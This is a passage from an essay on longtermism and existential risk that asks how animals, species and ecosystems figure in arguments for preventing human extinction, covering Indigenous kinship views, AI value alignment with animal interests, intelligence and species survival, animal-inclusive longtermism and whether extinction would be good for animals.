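Schuster and Woods state LaDuke's claim too strongly, without exceptions. The ancestors of the Māori hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries of reaching New Zealand, long before any European arrived. LaDuke's own words, quoted in documenta 14's *Writing the Ecocide-Genocide Knot*, are more careful. She writes of a direct relationship "between the loss of cultural diversity and the loss of biodiversity", and says that enclaves of biodiversity remain wherever Indigenous peoples do. The two may have survived together partly because settlers left places alone that were hard to reach or farm. But that can't explain the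 link in the case of the buffalo, whose destruction took away a people's food, clothing and shelter.

Bostrom's categories make it easy to miss that the loss of the buffalo and the destruction of Lakota life were largely the same event. In his scheme, the first is a threat to biodiversity, which is global and endurable, while the second is local and terminal.

The Lakota's loss is a good reason to protect buffalo, but not a beetle that nobody has ever seen. LaDuke's tradition offers a broader reason, since someone who thinks of salmon as relatives doesn't need to show that they are useful. Tikkun explains an Anishinaabe teaching about "all my relatives", who may have hands, roots, paws, fins or hooves. Schuster and Woods find a similar idea in the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, who describes people and other living things as kin who depend on one another, with no final goal and nobody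 to rescue them.

### What a machine would learn about animals

In AI research, "value alignment" means making an AI system pursue what humans value. Schuster and Woods point out that human values conflict with the interests of other animals, and that Bostrom and his colleagues seem to give alignment with machines a higher priority than alignment with animals.

The scale of farming shows how serious the conflict is. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, or about ten for every living person. Roughly nine in ten are chickens, most of which live for about six weeks. The researcher Alison Mood and her colleagues estimated that fish farms also killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.

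A machine that learned its values from human behaviour might infer that a hen's suffering matters less than the price of an egg. It would be well aligned with most of its users but very bad for hens. The way people treat hens also resembles what Bostrom fears from a superintelligence, because farmers don't hate hens but have other goals and far more power.

Bostrom could reply that animals need aligned machines too, since the paper-clip machine in his thought experiment would kill every animal on Earth as well as every person. But human control of such machines protects animals only if the people in control care about them.

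Some people who study global catastrophes have taken up this problem. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued in 2021 that research on AI ethics mostly ignores non-humans, except for work on whether AI systems themselves have moral status. They want researchers, companies and governments to treat non-humans as having intrinsic value. This would affect which AI projects people choose, what principles they adopt and how they account for the environmental harm from computing. Owe and Baum deliberately leave open which non-humans count and how to weigh their interests against human interests.

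### The welfare of animals and the worth of species

A hen, a species of orchid and a coral reef could all have intrinsic value, but for different reasons. A hen could have it because it can suffer, which a species can't do even if each of its members can. People who care only about welfare want sentient animals to have good lives, and they want a species to survive if that helps. Others think species and ecosystems are valuable in themselves, and would regret the loss of a rare warbler even if its last members died painlessly and equally contented common birds replaced them. Critics often don't distinguish between these concerns, as when Schuster and Woods write of risks to "ecosystems, animals, and the planet".

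Concern for species can conflict with concern for the welfare of individual animals. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters scattered poisoned bait over South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, to kill the rats that ships had brought there. The poison kills over several days by causing internal bleeding. A survey in 2018 found no rats left, and the South Georgia pipit, a songbird that lives nowhere else, has recovered. For people who value species, this was a clear success. People who count only welfare have to weigh the rats' pain against the pain of all the chicks that rats would have gone on eating.

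Wild animals in general present a much larger conflict. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a season. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of her offspring will live to breed, and nearly all the rest will starve or be eaten within weeks. O'Brien and some other philosophers think most wild animals have bad lives. If they are right, a company that ruins a rich fishing ground may reduce suffering, and a conservationist who restores it may increase suffering.

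But the number of deaths doesn't show how bad the lives are. Nobody knows whether a newly hatched cod, a few millimetres long, can feel anything. Many deaths are quick, and the adults may enjoy much of their lives. O'Brien's assumption, which he doesn't try to prove, is a good reason to find out more but a weak basis for destroying anything.

Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, finds merit in O'Brien's main argument for including animals and thinks longtermists should also consider environmental values more widely. They would then need a way to weigh the existence of a reef against the pain of the fish that live in it, and they couldn't do this by adding up lives, because a reef isn't itself a life.

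### Whether intelligence helps a species survive

Like Greaves, others think intelligence makes humans special, and many regard it as evolution's greatest success. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, August 2026) argues that nobody has shown this success. Klotz compares how long various groups have lasted, to avoid judging success by what humans happen to be good at.

| Group | Approximate time on Earth |
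|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7 to 3.5 billion years |
| Nautiloids | 500 million years |
| Horseshoe crabs | Over 450 million years |
| Sharks | Over 400 million years |
| Crocodilians | 250 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years |

Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as humans without anything like general intelligence. Klotz also notes that the animals that survived the mass extinction after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Studies of which animals survived don't list intelligence among the reasons. Among living mammals, species with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

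Klotz adds what he calls the existential risk paradox. Humans needed about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it, and he expects even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence to carry the same danger.

The table's comparison is lopsided because it sets a single species beside whole lineages. No species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. The lineage has contained many species, and all but four have died out. It would be fairer to compare that lineage with mammals, which are more than 200 million years old, or at least with primates, which are more than 55 million. *Homo sapiens* has a short record mainly because it is new. Klotz acknowledges another bias, that the ancient groups alive today happened to survive while many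 equally simple ones did not.

Mass extinctions can't test general intelligence either, since no animal alive at the time had it. They suggest only that a slightly larger brain was not much help. Intelligence may not be unique in creating danger. As Klotz notes, cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen. The oxygen poisoned many of the organisms then alive and may have helped cause an ice age that covered much of the planet. Living things without intelligence can change their surroundings enough to endanger themselves, and they can't recognize the danger and stop.

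The reply that Klotz finds most compelling is that an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He calls this speculative because no such species has yet prevented its own extinction. It became less speculative in 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by roughly half an hour. Bostrom thinks an asteroid would probably have to be between 3 and 10 kilometres across to wipe out humanity. One 10 kilometres across would have about 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so people are still far from being able to stop it reliably. Horseshoe crabs will never be able to deflect an asteroid, although they have survived so far without that ability.

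How long something lasts also doesn't show how much it matters. A strain of bacteria that persists for three billion years isn't more valuable than a child who dies at three. Klotz grants this: he distinguishes survival value from moral value, and accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be worth having however briefly they exist. Existential-risk researchers already agree with much of the rest of his argument, since they also think human inventions are the greatest danger to humanity. His argument is more of a problem for people who welcome machine successors because they expect greater intelligence to be safer or longer-lasting.

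### Counting animals in the long-term future

In *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, O'Brien gives longtermists three reasons to include animals: there are a great many of them, they can suffer, and people can influence their futures. *Animals and Longtermism* argues that caring about the distant future doesn't commit anyone to caring mainly about the humans in it. A person who wants the future to go well for all sentient beings is as much a longtermist as Bostrom.

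Browning and Veit (2022), in *Longtermism and animals*, argue that there will probably be so many animals, and that they are so likely to suffer, that their interests may sometimes outweigh those of humans. This doesn't require anyone to think that a fish matters as much as a person. By one estimate, as many as 10¹⁵ fish and other aquatic vertebrates are alive today. If each counted for only a ten-thousandth as much as a human being, together they would count for

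10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10¹¹,

or as much as a hundred billion people, about twelve times the world's population.

The result depends on the figure of one ten-thousandth, which is only an example. The published version, *Longtermism and Animals*, explains that animals of different species may have stronger or weaker interests, or feel more or less pleasure and pain overall, so researchers urgently need ways to compare them. Such comparisons need not bring back the ranking by intelligence that critics like Colebrook might worry about. If what counts is how much an animal feels, intelligence could raise or lower the figure. It allows people to dread an operation for weeks, but it also allows them to understand that the pain will stop, which a fox in a trap can't know.

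Taking animal well-being seriously has uncomfortable results for defenders who say they value happiness and not intelligence. O'Brien, in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that if well-being adds up, a huge number of animals whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of much happier humans. The comparison also depends on how much well-being each kind of animal gets from the same resources. The food that one person eats in a day would feed roughly 170 mice. If a mouse's life contains more than a 170th as much well-being as a human life of the same length, the food would produce more well-being if it went to mice, with a few people kept to look after them until machines could.

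Hardly any defenders want this future. A defender who rejects it can value knowledge or moral understanding for more than the happiness they bring, but that gives up the simplest answer to the critics. A defender could also deny that well-being simply adds up, but that would also weaken Bostrom's argument from the number of future lives.

Browning thinks the question of animals is urgent because people may soon fix their values for a very long time, for example through the design of AI systems. If they do so while most people accept factory farming, the mistake could persist long after they die. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* therefore recommends building a movement whose concern eventually extends to invertebrates, wild animals and perhaps artificial minds, since nobody knows which will matter most.

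### Humans as protectors of other species

Ord's argument that humans are the only known moral agents also matters for the survival of other species, because no other animal can decide to save a species. People have sometimes done this well. From the 1950s, vets vaccinated cattle around the Serengeti against rinderpest, a disease that also killed wild animals. The wildebeest population there rose from about a quarter of a million to more than a million, and in 2011 the world was officially declared free of the disease.

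At present, though, humans are the main threat to other species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists more than 48,000 species as threatened, mostly because of farming, hunting, logging and other human activities. Natural mass extinctions are much rarer, with only five in the past 450 million years, so if humans disappeared, the next one would probably be a very long way off. Wild species would have time to spread and diversify, since ecosystems recovered from even the worst mass extinction, 252 million years ago, in about eight or nine million years.

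Someone who values species for their own sake might expect most of them to do better without humans for tens of millions of years. Over a billion years, that could change, because the Sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for complex life, and only a species with advanced technology could take other living things somewhere else. This gives that person a reason to care about human survival, and even about space travel, but only if humans would choose to take other species with them.

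### Whether animals would be better off without humans

In *Would extinction be so bad?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp (2021) doubts whether the survival of life on Earth is good at all. He imagines an asteroid that will end all life on the planet and asks whether someone who could deflect it should do so. He borrows the philosopher C. I. Lewis's test of judging an outcome by imagining going through every experience in it. Crisp says that if God offered him the chance to live through all the pleasures and pains that would occur if life continued, he would refuse.

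Crisp also describes a person being tortured by electric shock. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of pleasure could make up for an hour of such pain. If so, it would be best to let the asteroid hit. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that people should think about the question far more than they have.

Lewis's test is a strange guide, because nobody has to live more than one life, and the prospect of billions in a row might be unbearable even if each were pleasant. Crisp also doesn't mention that if nothing can outweigh an hour of suffering as bad as torture, it would be better for 10¹⁶ happy people never to exist than for one of them to suffer such an hour. Many survivors of torture are glad to be alive. This doesn't prove that their later happiness outweighs the pain, but it should make other people hesitate to say that it can't.

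Crisp's asteroid kills everything, but a pandemic might kill only humans, and *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the two cases. According to the post, the end of all life could be good if the suffering of wild animals makes the present world bad on balance and that will not change. If only humans died out, that suffering would continue. Farming would stop, and the animals left in locked sheds would starve and not be replaced. Wild animals would then spread over the fields, and if most of their lives are bad, total welfare might soon be lower than before.

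Whether human extinction would be good or bad for animals therefore depends on what humans would otherwise have done. The table covers only the interests of animals, and compares an extinction that kills only humans with four ways people might behave if they survived.

| What humans would do if they survived | Extinction, if most wild lives are good | Extinction, if most wild lives are bad |
|---|---|---|
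| Keep factory farms and clear more wild land | Better | Uncertain |
| End factory farming and protect wild species from disasters | Worse | Better, because protection would prolong bad lives |
| End factory farming and improve wild animals' lives | Worse | Worse |
| Take factory farms to other planets | Better | Probably better |

Human survival is better for animals on both assumptions only if people learn to improve life in the wild, which they barely know how to do. The last row makes some longtermists uneasy. A forum post titled *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* describes its author's fear that people who fight extinction are causing "astronomical harm". Rowe (2020), in *Should longtermists mostly think about animals?*, concludes that utilitarians who take the distant future seriously should care most about wild animals, though he is not a total utilitarian himself.

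None of this would justify killing anyone, for the same reason that a president may not bomb Germany to protect future lives, but it does affect how strong the case for preventing extinction is. A defender of that case who counts animals has to predict that humanity will treat them better than it does now. There is some evidence that it will. Several countries have banned battery cages for hens, and many people today worry about animals that their grandparents hardly thought about. But the number of farmed animals has grown enormously over the same period, so the harm has increased along with the moral progress.

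The long view can also make today's animals seem unimportant. If factory farming lasted another 200 years at its present size, it would kill about 16 trillion land animals. If people later found a way to improve the lives of just 2% of the 10¹⁵ aquatic vertebrates, they would help 20 trillion at once. A longtermist might conclude that hens in cages now matter little compared with humanity's survival. *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?* proposes that people should set aside the suffering of billions of farmed animals only if they would also set aside the suffering of millions of human beings in comparable conditions. Very few longtermists would do so if millions of people were living in battery cages.
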